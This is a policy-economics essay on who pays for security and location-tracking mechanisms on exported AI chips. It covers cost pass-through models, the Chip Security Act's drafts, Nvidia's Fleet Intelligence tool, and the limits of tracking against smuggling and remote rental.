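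Market power also raises the total burden. A monopolist already charges its most profitable price, so raising the price slightly recovers almost none of a new cost. A cost of $1 per chip therefore lowers its profit by about $1 per chip, and buyers also pay the higher price. With linear demand, the price rises by $0.50, so the monopolist and its buyers together lose about $1.50 for every dollar the mechanism costs.

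Most cloud markets fall somewhere between monopoly and full competition. If *n* equal companies each decide how much capacity to offer and demand is linear, they pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of a cost they all face. Four companies would pass on 80 percent. A cost that only one of the four faces raises the market price by 20 percent of that cost, so that company bears most of it. Small neoclouds probably pay more per chip for customer identity checks than large rivals do. They can recover most of the cost that every company faces, but little of the excess.

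### From chip to cloud to lab

In a worked example, a chip costs its designer $12,500 to make and sells for $50,000. Cloud providers spend another $50,000 per chip on servers, networking, buildings and electricity. Because they compete hard, they charge only their total cost of $100,000 for the use of the chip over its life. One lab buys that computing power and sells the output to users for $118,750 per chip. At that price, users buy the output of 750,000 chips. Their demand is linear, and each $1 increase in the lab's price reduces sales by the output of 40 chips. Given that demand, $50,000 is the most profitable price for the designer and $118,750 is the most profitable price for the lab.

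Now the law requires a mechanism that adds $500 to the cost of making each chip. Both companies reset their prices.

| Stage | Price before | Price after | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer sells the chip | $50,000 | $50,250 | +$250 | $374 million |
| Clouds rent it out | $100,000 | $100,250 | +$250 | none |
| Lab sells the output | $118,750 | $118,875 | +$125 | $187 million |
| Users buy the output | | | | $93 million |

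The designer absorbs half of the $500, the clouds pass the other half on to the lab, and the lab passes half of that on to users, whose prices rise by about 0.1 percent. The mechanisms cost $373 million, but the losses add up to $654 million. The difference comes from 5,000 chips that are no longer bought, each of which would have produced output worth about $56,000 more than it cost to supply.

If the law instead makes the clouds install the mechanism, at the same $500 cost, the designer cuts its price to $49,750, the clouds still charge $100,250, and every loss in the table stays the same. In this example, then, the clouds gain nothing if the duty moves to the designer.

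Contracts delay these effects. A cloud company that has rented out its chips for three years at a fixed price has to bear any new cost until it can renegotiate. The model also assumes that sellers set a price that buyers can only accept or refuse, whereas Nvidia's largest customers are a handful of companies big enough to bargain. The largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia earned in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

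### Design costs and sold-out factories

The $500 in the example was a cost per chip, but designing a mechanism is a one-off cost. If a designer spends $50 million on engineering, its profit is (*p* − *c*)(*a* − *p*) minus $50 million. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which price is most profitable, so the designer keeps its price the same and bears the whole cost, at least at first.

Over several years, design costs can raise prices by driving companies out of the market. In the earlier example, a $50 million design effort cost a large company $10 per chip and a small one $2,500. The small company cannot add $2,500 to its price, because the large one has no reason to raise its own. The small company has to accept lower profits or drop the product. If it leaves, the remaining sellers face less competition and can raise their prices, perhaps by more than the mechanism cost. Subsidizing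 small designers' engineering costs would address this problem directly, whereas a subsidy per chip would go mostly to the market leader.

Shortages also stop sellers from passing on costs. Suppose a designer can get only 100,000 chips from its manufacturer this quarter and charges the highest price at which it can sell them all. A mechanism that costs $50 per chip doesn't change how many chips exist or what buyers will pay. If the designer raised the price by $50, some chips would go unsold, so it keeps the price and earns $50 less on each. In the competitive formula, supply elasticity is zero, so pass-through is also zero. This holds only while the cost is much smaller than the margin. A cost of $40,000 on the chip in the example would make production unprofitable, and supply would shrink.

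It also assumes that the seller was already charging all it could. In a shortage, some sellers keep prices lower and make customers wait, perhaps to protect a long relationship. Such a seller could raise its price at any time, and a new legal duty is a convenient occasion to do so, but theory offers little basis for predicting whether it will.

When chips are sold out, the seller bears the cost of adding a $50 part, but final users bear the cost of a mechanism that slows all chips down. If every chip loses 5 percent of its speed and nobody can buy more chips, the world has 5 percent less computing power. With a demand elasticity of 1, the price of a given amount of computing then rises by 5.3 percent. The chips' owners earn as much as before, while their customers get less computing for the same total spending. If only exported chips are slower, their owners cannot raise prices this way,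 because customers can rent faster chips elsewhere.

Shortages end as manufacturers build new capacity. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which suggests the company expects to get many more chips. Pass-through should rise as supply becomes more flexible.

### What prices in the AI chain reveal

The closest thing to a direct test is the charge that the US government tried to collect on chips for China. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It then expected Nvidia to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told US lawmakers that he had refused because he saw no legal basis for the payment, according to News Made Clear's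 *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). A charge that the seller refuses to pay provides little evidence about pass-through, but it does show that naming a payer achieves little without a law that binds that payer.

The next attempt had a firmer mechanism. Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In theory, the effect on Chinese buyers varies widely with the shape of demand. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, which is close to Nvidia's overall margin, and the government takes 25 percent of the sale price. Nvidia would have to charge $33.33 to keep $25 after the tariff, so the tariff acts like an $8.33 increase in cost. With linear demand,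 the price rises by half of that, to about $104, so the buyer pays $4 more and Nvidia keeps $22 less per chip. With constant-elasticity demand, the price stays at four times cost, including the tariff's effect, and rises to $133. Nvidia still keeps $100 per chip but sells about a third fewer.

Actual sales were too small to narrow this range. Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first limited deliveries in August. The US licences were thought to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.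 In November Nvidia said it would end the sales.

Even a complete list of H200 prices would be hard to interpret. When licences limit how many chips a buyer can have, the seller, much like one with a sold-out factory, would probably bear most of the tariff. We could infer little from that about who would pay for a mechanism on chips that anyone can buy. The prices would also reflect China's wish to support its own chipmakers and buyers' fear that Washington would change its policy again.

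Memory prices should be a better guide to whether chip designers would pass on the cost of a location check. Designers buy memory from other companies, and its price swings by much more than a check would ever cost. The designer pays first, then may or may not raise chip prices. Profit margins alone don't settle which happens. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, of 74.8 percent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and secwatch.observer gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as 71 to 72 percent. Either more expensive memory or the launch of a new generation of chips could explain such a fall.

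Even if memory were the only cause, the fall in the margin would not show whether the company absorbed the cost or passed it on. The margin on a product that sells for $100 and costs the seller $25.20 would fall to 71.5 percent if costs rose by $3.30 and the price stayed the same. It would also fall to 71.5 percent if costs rose by $4.60 and the seller passed on the full increase, because the same profit would be a smaller share of a higher price. Measuring pass-through requires monthly data on the price of a particular chip and the cost of its memory.

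The cost of location checks is far too small to detect in chip rental prices, where it would appear if cloud providers, who pay it first, passed it on to their customers. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the most expensive landmark network discussed earlier, at $12.50 per chip per year, adds 0.14 cents an hour, or 0.07 percent of the rent. A 5 percent slowdown would cost about 10 cents an hour and might be visible, but rents also change when a faster chip arrives or a large data centre opens.

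Comparing chip rents in different places would remove some of this noise. Nvidia's tracking requirement applies only outside the United States, so a researcher could compare rents for the same type of chip in Ohio and Malaysia before and after the requirement took effect. A new chip generation should affect rents in both places, while the requirement affects only the Malaysian rent. But the new US export rules date from the same month and also treat the two places differently, so the comparison could measure only the combined effect of the requirement and the export rules.

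Model prices are even harder to interpret. A lab could recover what it spends on filters and evaluations by raising the price of its model, but it could also limit free use, slow down its answers or serve a smaller model. When a lab releases a new model at a new price, the price change combines the effect of compliance costs with the effects of everything else that changed. The cleanest test would compare prices among companies that host the same open-weight model, if some had to run a filter and others did not. If their services were otherwise the same, the price difference would be what customers pay for the filter.

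### Who could absorb the cost

Nvidia can afford almost any mechanism that engineers have seriously proposed. It reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. At that rate, it earns enough in about 21 minutes to cover the most expensive landmark network for a year, which would cost $12.5 million. Petrie and Aarne thought regulation could raise buyers' costs by 5 percent, with an upper figure of 20 percent. If Nvidia gave up 5 percent of its data-centre revenue to match that increase, it would lose $5.4 billion a quarter, or 7 percent of its operating income. Giving up 20 percent would take $21.5 billion, or 28 percent.

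But a company that can absorb a cost may still pass it on. In the linear example, the designer passed on half of the $500 while earning a 75 percent margin, because that was most profitable. Nvidia, the leading supplier, is profitable enough that a mandate on chip designers would not endanger it. This weakens the argument that only public money could pay for basic location checks, but not the argument for helping a small rival.

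Companies with thin margins pass more of a new cost on to their customers. Suppose a neocloud keeps $5 of every $100 it earns. A new cost of $1 per $100 of revenue takes a fifth of its profit, and a cost of $6 puts it out of business unless it raises its price. If all its rivals face the same cost, they will all raise prices and survive. If the compliance duty applies only to American companies or only to exported chips, the neocloud may lose customers to competitors that avoid it.

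An AI lab that is still spending investors' money to win users may instead keep its price unchanged, so that its shareholders pay for the filters. This can last only as long as investors are willing to keep funding the lab, and users may bear the cost later.

### Why the legal payer matters when people can cheat

Jenkin's result fails when one party can evade a charge more easily than another. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016) tested this with American diesel taxes in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*. Diesel passes from prime suppliers, which hold it at bulk terminals, through distributors to retail stations. Every state taxes diesel for road use, but states have differed in which of these companies must send in the money.

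A distributor could cheat by reporting road diesel as heating oil, which is chemically almost the same but exempt from the tax. In a "daisy chain", a distributor sold fuel through a series of dummy companies, often only on paper, until the one that owed the tax disappeared. Others bought fuel in a low-tax state and sold it in a high-tax one.

Evasion lowers the pass-through of a tax because it works like a subsidy to those who cheat. Suppose a fuel tax is 20 cents a gallon and some stations evade it on a quarter of their fuel, so they pay 15 cents on average. If new stations can easily open, competition drives the price down until it covers only 15 cents of tax plus the cost of hiding the fuel. Honest stations, which pay the full 20 cents, cannot match that price and may close. If the state then collects the tax from a company that cannot evade it, the price at the pump goes up.

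The study's 2013 working paper, *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, covers 1986 to 2006. In 1986, 37 states collected diesel tax from distributors and the rest from retailers. States changed the collection point 29 times over the period, and 28 of those changes moved it up the supply chain, towards the prime suppliers. The economists compared monthly retail prices within each state before and after its change, controlling for nationwide movements in the price of diesel, local unemployment, cold weather and taxes in neighbouring states.

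When retailers had to pay, a 10-cent increase in the tax raised the pump price by 8.8 cents. The price rose by 1.0 cent more when distributors had to pay instead, and by 2.1 cents more when prime suppliers did. In the prime suppliers' case, the total rise of 10.9 cents implies that they passed on 109 percent of the tax, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish this from 100 percent.

Two further results support evasion as the explanation. The quantity of taxed diesel rose by 6.7 percent when states moved collection from retailers to distributors, and by 8.2 percent when they moved it from retailers to prime suppliers. In states that collected from suppliers, a tax increase also raised the wholesale price, which accounted for the extra increase at the pump. An unrelated change at retail stations is therefore unlikely to have caused it.

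The evidence is weaker for the move from distributors to suppliers. Pass-through rose there too, but the taxed quantity didn't clearly change, so evasion may not be the reason. The size of the retail effect is also uncertain. In one test among states that moved collection from retailers to distributors, pass-through rose by 0.68, compared with 0.10 in the main estimate. The working paper also groups observations by month instead of by state when calculating the uncertainty of its price estimates, which probably makes them look more precise than they are. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because prices and collections both changed at the time of the reform.

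AI chip designers are good candidates for compliance duties because there are few of them, they have reputations and assets to lose, and a regulator can watch them closely. Resellers are numerous, and some exist only on paper. If each reseller has to spend $100 per server on checking buyers, one that skips the checks can undercut an honest competitor by up to $100. Moving the duty to the designer would end that advantage, but it would also raise the price for buyers who now pay less because their reseller skips the checks.

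The diesel comparison is a stronger argument for making chip designers pay to install a compliance mechanism than for making them responsible for everything that happens afterwards. A supplier pays the diesel tax once, before the fuel leaves the terminal, and nothing a retailer does later can undo the payment. A chip, however, has to stay where its owner promised for years after the designer has sold it. The designer can refuse service to owners who switch the mechanism off, but it can't physically stop them from moving the chip.

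### Placing the loss on someone who can prevent it

Shifting liability requires a rule for choosing who bears the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that it should be whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply. That party then takes the precautions that cost less than the losses they are expected to prevent. The regulator doesn't have to know which precautions those are.

Suppose a reseller sells 100 servers containing 800 chips. There is a 5 percent chance that the servers will be diverted to a foreign military, which would do $10 million of harm. A thorough investigation of the buyer would cost $50,000 and reduce the chance to 1 percent, cutting the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000. A reseller that has to pay for the full harm will therefore investigate. But if the chip designer could achieve the same reduction with a location check that costs $10 per chip, or $8,000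 in all, the designer should bear the loss because it can reduce the risk more cheaply.

If bargaining were free and easy, it would matter as little which party was liable as it does for Jenkin's tax, because a liable reseller would pay the designer to add the location check. In practice, a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur can't commission a firmware update from Nvidia. When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi advised choosing the party best placed to find that avoider and strike a deal. Here that is probably the designer, which can write conditions into its sales contracts and require buyers to pass them on.

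In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when the liable party cannot pay or is unlikely to be caught. If the reseller in the example has only $500,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that, however great the harm. Its expected loss is then 5 percent of $500,000, or $25,000, without the investigation and $5,000 with it. The investigation would cost $50,000 and save the reseller only $20,000, so it doesn't investigate.

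A low chance of detection has a similar effect even on a rich company. If the authorities trace only one diversion in ten, investigating lowers the company's expected penalty from $50,000 to $10,000. The $40,000 saved does not cover the cost of the investigation. Lawmakers can correct this by raising the penalty. A fine of $100 million per detected case would restore the full incentive for a company that can pay it. It would not change the incentive for the reseller with $500,000, because the smaller fine would already bankrupt it.

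| Reseller's situation | Expected penalty without investigation | With investigation | Saving from a $50,000 investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always caught, can pay in full | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Always caught, has $500,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Caught one time in ten, can pay in full | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Caught one time in ten, has $500,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $2,000 |

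Shavell concluded that direct regulation has the advantage over liability when harm can exceed a company's assets or when the company is likely to escape a claim. Chip smuggling fits both conditions. Nobody whose chips are missing from a data centre in Malaysia has a reason to report it, and the damage to national security is so hard to value that a court could not easily award it to anyone. Liability suits hyperscalers and chip designers much better, since they have assets and expect to be in business next year. (Card networks had a similar advantage when they moved fraud losses to merchants, because they could see each fraudulent payment and take the money directly.)

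Lawmakers could also make small resellers post a bond, which they would forfeit if chips went missing. This secures money for the regulator before anything goes wrong. A $10 million bond that costs 2 percent a year would add $200,000 to a reseller's annual expenses, or $250 per chip if it sells 800 chips a year and $2.50 if it sells 80,000. Many small resellers would leave the market. The remaining ones would be easier to monitor, but honest customers in places that only small resellers serve would have fewer ways to buy chips legally.

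## AI chip tracking so far: from optional tool to condition of sale

In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced a bill that would require exporters of AI chips to verify where the chips end up. Congress still hadn't passed it by the end of November 2026, but by then Nvidia had made its tracking software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia doesn't charge for the software, but customers pay the cost of running it.

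### A bill and an optional tool

Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a Senate version of the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version with three more sponsors from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, meaning any technical or physical means of detecting that a chip has been diverted. The findings in the *Chip Security Act* (2025) also describe a possible benefit for industry, since better detection might allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries.

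At this stage the bill had cost companies only what they spent on lobbying. Some commentators and policymakers wanted to go beyond tracking and suggested that exported chips should carry kill switches, which would allow remote shutdown. Nvidia responded in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), arguing that hackers would exploit the same access. That is a good argument against a kill switch, because a thief who obtained the shutdown key could stop a whole data centre. It is a much weaker argument against a location check. The check adds some code that an attacker might exploit, but the chip only signs a reply and does not accept a shutdown command.

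In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service. According to Martin, Nvidia promoted it as a way for owners to see all their chips around the world on one display, monitor the health of the machines, and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the chips. The service estimates the chips' location from server-reported data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

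Nvidia paid to develop the service and charges nothing for it, so customers only have to spend their engineers' time installing and running it. A company with thousands of chips may find that worthwhile just to learn which ones are failing. A smuggler gains nothing from the tool and risks exposure, so when it is optional, the owners who use it are mostly those a regulator least needs to watch.

### What the committee text would require

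The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body for American chip companies, opposed the bill. Legis1, which tracks legislation, counted 31 lobbying firms registered on it and inferred from the wide range of organisations involved that it had not provoked serious corporate opposition, but lobbyists register whichever side they are on.

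The committee text lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and that choice largely determines who pays. A later version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), names three options and adds a general category. The text doesn't allocate the cost, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Who would probably pay first |
|---|---|---|
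| On-site audits or inventories | Somebody periodically counts the chips at the approved site | Exporter, or the customer if the sales contract requires it |
| Company attestations | An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, certifies that it can account for all its chips | Data-centre operator |
| Signal timing | The chip answers a landmark server | Chip designer |
| Other mechanisms | Anything else that Commerce finds convincing | Depends on the mechanism |

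"Attestation" here means a company's formal declaration, not a statement signed by a chip. To use this option, an American company would have to keep continuous control of its chips, including during repair and disposal. Microsoft or Google could probably do that at its own data centre in Malaysia with its existing staff. A Malaysian neocloud could use the option only if Commerce judged it reliable, and otherwise might have to pay for audits. Huizenga's text lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company, so the cost of owning the same chip could differ a good deal between the American company and the Malaysian one.

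The bill's deadlines have slipped since its introduction. Rehman (2026) compared the first version with the committee's in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the committee text at length.

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Reports of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
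| Assessment of better mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Adoption of better mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to require basic mechanisms, and better ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. By then many chips on sale today will be obsolete. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, caused the delays, which is a plausible guess.

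Huizenga's amendment, dated 28 June 2026, weakened the duties further. The committee text called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text calls for it only as far as it fits the recommendations Commerce will make to Congress. The committee text also required Commerce to demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, while under the June text Commerce "may" demand one. This would save exporters money, because each report requires an investigation, but failed checks are of little use to an enforcement agency if nobody reports them.

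The June text also limits costs in several ways. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the expensive sealed enclosures that some engineers have proposed are not part of the plan. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are companies like TSMC that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

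The text sets aside no money for exporters and directs Commerce to "develop incentives" without specifying any. CBO expects Commerce to spend $12 million on staff, but exporters and chip designers would be the first to pay the other costs. Commerce could also keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and could demand information for it from anyone in the supply chain, including the companies that guard the chips. The register is optional, but Rehman thinks it should be compulsory because a future treaty might need it.

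Commerce would have to study the costs that CBO left out. Its first report, due after 210 days, would cover the cost of the mechanisms. Later assessments would cover any loss of chip performance and the cost to an evader of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. That last figure would be especially useful because a mechanism that costs $10 per chip to install is a bad purchase if an evader can defeat it for $5.

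### November 2026

Nvidia first tied its tool, Fleet Intelligence, to a commercial benefit in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies there could still refuse to register with it, but they had to register to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's 6 November article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited a Bloomberg report.

The federal rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. It covers large data centres that serve Chinese companies, and it also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually risky. Exporters pay to apply for the licence, data centres pay to investigate their customers, and buyers have to wait for the licence decision. Richard Rudometkin of the reseller International Computer Concepts told Martin it was too early to say whether business would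 slow down, and that the rule could end up "vilifying an entire region".

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. Customers would use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide, continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, and appoint a chief compliance officer. BIS gets better evidence without paying for the system that produces it. Nvidia pays for the software, the visits and the new staff. Neoclouds must now pay to run the tool, and may pass some of that cost on to the labs that rent their chips.

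Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, didn't say which chips it covers and didn't explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The requirement would be about as strong as a licence condition if Nvidia stopped supplying companies that refused, but it would change little if Nvidia only sent them reminders.

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records hostility from both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether the country could trust such companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren,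 the senior Democrat, also blamed the government for letting Huang put profit before national security.

The bill had a breakthrough on the day of the hearing, when Scott first supported the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Its supporters had been trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

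Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which said they might publish the final text within days. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law soon, but its final wording could still differ from both the March and June versions.

It is unclear whether the bill caused Nvidia's change of policy. Nvidia may have built the tool to show Congress that a law was unnecessary, or to be ready for one. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation after the Megaspeed affair, over which Huang briefly lost his job in mid-November. Nvidia took the step in Southeast Asia shortly before Huang resigned and before the federal rule took effect, so neither event can be the whole explanation, although Nvidia could have seen both coming. Answering the question would require comparing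 Nvidia with a similar chip designer that faced no bill, rule or scandal. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, escaped the scandal but faces the same bill and rule.

### How many chips the tool covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It has not said how many chips it has sold, so outsiders can only estimate the share covered. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter. Even if it earned $100,000 per chip, including the networking equipment sold with it, it sold more than a million chips in those three months. The tool therefore covers the equivalent of at most about a tenth of one quarter's sales, and a far smaller share of all Nvidia chips in use.

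The 100,000 figure also predates the requirement for all foreign neoclouds, so it mostly reflects voluntary use, with perhaps some early registrations from Southeast Asia. A better measure of the requirement's effect would be the share of chips at non-US neoclouds that report to the tool six months from now. Nvidia could easily publish that number.

Attestation through the tool works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations, according to a Tech Times report that Voltgrid News cites. The older H100 and H200 can presumably still send health and location data, but a dishonest owner could alter it more easily without a signature from the chip. The limitation may be in the software, since engineers have already built a prototype location check for the H100. Nvidia would have to pay to extend attestation to chips it has already sold, and it would earn nothing from doing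 so unless customers or regulators insisted.

BIS is only beginning to have the chance to rely on the tool. Customers can show its data to an auditor, but Nvidia did not commit in its announcement to sending the data to BIS between audits. If a chip disappears the day after an audit, Nvidia may know months before the government does.

### The arguments over a legal duty

The SIA objects to the bill on grounds of feasibility, burden and lost foreign trust. A location check that works in a demonstration may still give unclear results for thousands of chips on slow internet routes, in warehouses or under repair, and the committee text would make companies explain each failure to BIS. Chip companies would have to keep accounting for products they no longer own and may have sold through several middlemen. A foreign bank or government may also not want hardware in its data centre that reports to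 an American company, however harmless the report, and providing the mechanism free would not ease that distrust.

The industry's position on feasibility has become hard to maintain for new chips. Nvidia privately told Foster that the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. Foster's account of a private conversation would not settle much by itself, especially since he co-wrote the bill. But Nvidia has since made a tracking tool compulsory for customers around the world, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the tool didn't work. The SIA's point still stands for older chips and for how many false alarms a compulsory system would produce.

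Supporters argue that the bill would cost little and that present enforcement is weak. In CSET's simulation, signal timing did better than physical inspections on cost, and the June text avoids the most expensive options by not requiring new hardware. BIS has to police a worldwide trade with a small staff and a lot of paperwork. Some supporters also think tracking would help exporters. The bill could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partner countries, according to the bill text quoted in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

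Rudometkin's comments support this last argument. He told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval to buy chips. He did not ask who would pay for it. For a reseller waiting on a licence, the delay probably costs far more than the software.

The bill would still matter after Nvidia's announcement, because a private requirement has weaknesses that a law would not. Nvidia can relax it for a customer that places large orders, decide which companies count as neoclouds, or drop it when Congress loses interest. The requirement also applies only to Nvidia's chips, so a neocloud that dislikes tracking could buy from AMD instead. That gives Nvidia a reason not to enforce it too strictly. The bill would remove that reason by binding both companies.

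But the bill would not guarantee good checks. Rehman points out that it describes inspections only as "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Inspecting a sample of chips is very likely to reveal missing ones only if the owner can't prepare for the inspection. If Commerce chose announced annual visits, exporters could spend millions and comply fully with the law while an organised smuggler kept smuggling much as before.

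### Smuggling and remote rental

CSET cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. At $37,500 each, the price implied by the deal that sent chips to Russia through India, they would be worth about $17 billion. The estimate is uncertain, but even a quarter of that number would be more chips than Fleet Intelligence now covers.

Fleet Intelligence would have helped with only some of them. A dummy server like those in the Super Micro indictment has no working chip to answer a cryptographic challenge, so a signed check would expose a substitution that an inspector reading serial numbers might miss. But many of the chips smuggled in those years were probably from generations for which the tool doesn't support attestation. Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds, but Nvidia hasn't said that it covers universities or companies that buy chips for their own use.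 Kondi's trade records suggest that some chips reach China through such buyers. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

Remote rental is a more basic limitation, because a location check can't show who is using a chip. At the hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such rental was generally legal until November 2026. It probably became more attractive as smuggling grew riskier, and better tracking probably encourages it further, because a company that can no longer get chips into China has more reason to rent them elsewhere.

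The remote-access rule is meant to close this route, and it shifts the cost from the chip designer to the data centre. A computer can check that a chip hasn't moved, but it takes an investigator to find out whether a startup in Singapore belongs to a parent company in Shenzhen, and ownership can change whenever somebody sells shares. The rule may need a firmer legal basis, and Nvidia has said it would support a law that explicitly authorises the rule.

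Nobody yet knows whether any of these measures has reduced evasion, because there is no reliable count of smuggled chips from before November 2026 and no count at all from after it. Fewer seizures next year could mean less smuggling, more skilful smugglers or a switch to remote rental. The 100,000 chips enrolled in the tool can't serve as evidence either, because most of their owners volunteered. If few of those chips go missing, the most likely reason is that honest companies signed up first.

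Differences in the tool's coverage might eventually let researchers measure its effect on smuggling. If attestation makes Blackwell chips harder to smuggle than H200s, the black-market price of a Blackwell in China should rise relative to the price of an H200 once Nvidia enforces the requirement. Other policies could distort this measure, notably a US ban that applies to only one of the chips, so researchers would need prices from well before and well after enforcement begins.

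### Would tracking send buyers to Chinese chips?

The industry's most serious economic warning is that tracking will drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. American companies would lose sales, and the United States would be unable to track the chips those customers buy. In China itself, two other policies have already caused most of the lost sales.

US export limits are the first cause. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, he excluded the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips, as Newsday reported. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures bound for the defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Tracking can't reduce sales that the law already forbids. The H200 came with case-by-case licensing and a 25 percent charge, described in Fox Business' *Trump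 administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, and both discouraged buyers regardless of tracking.

Beijing also held sales back by restricting imports of the H200. Concern about tracking may have played a small part. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. This is the best evidence that a proposal alone can damage trust. But Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and might well have raised a different security concern if no one had proposed tracking.

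The argument matters more in countries that can still choose freely between American and Chinese chips. Suppose a neocloud in Brazil can buy an American chip for $50,000 or an untracked Chinese one for $25,000 that does half as much work. Each chip also needs $50,000 worth of servers, buildings and electricity. The American chip therefore costs $100,000 in total, and the two Chinese chips needed to match it cost $150,000. The neocloud would have to value freedom from tracking at $50,000 per American chip before it switched. A landmark network costs at most $12.50 per chip a year, so the expense of tracking will not change the decision.

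Distrust of tracking might lead some buyers to choose Chinese chips. A foreign ministry that fears American surveillance, or fears that a future American government will cut off its supply, could decide that independence is worth $50,000. More buyers will make that choice if Chinese chips improve. If the Chinese chip in the example did 75 percent as much work as the American one, matching the American chip would cost $100,000, and even a mild dislike of tracking would be enough to make a buyer choose the Chinese chip. Commerce could reduce the distrust by limiting what the mechanism reports. Huizenga's text would already require the department to explain how the rules apply in countries with strict laws on data privacy or on keeping data at home, and to assess every year how competitive foreign chips have become.

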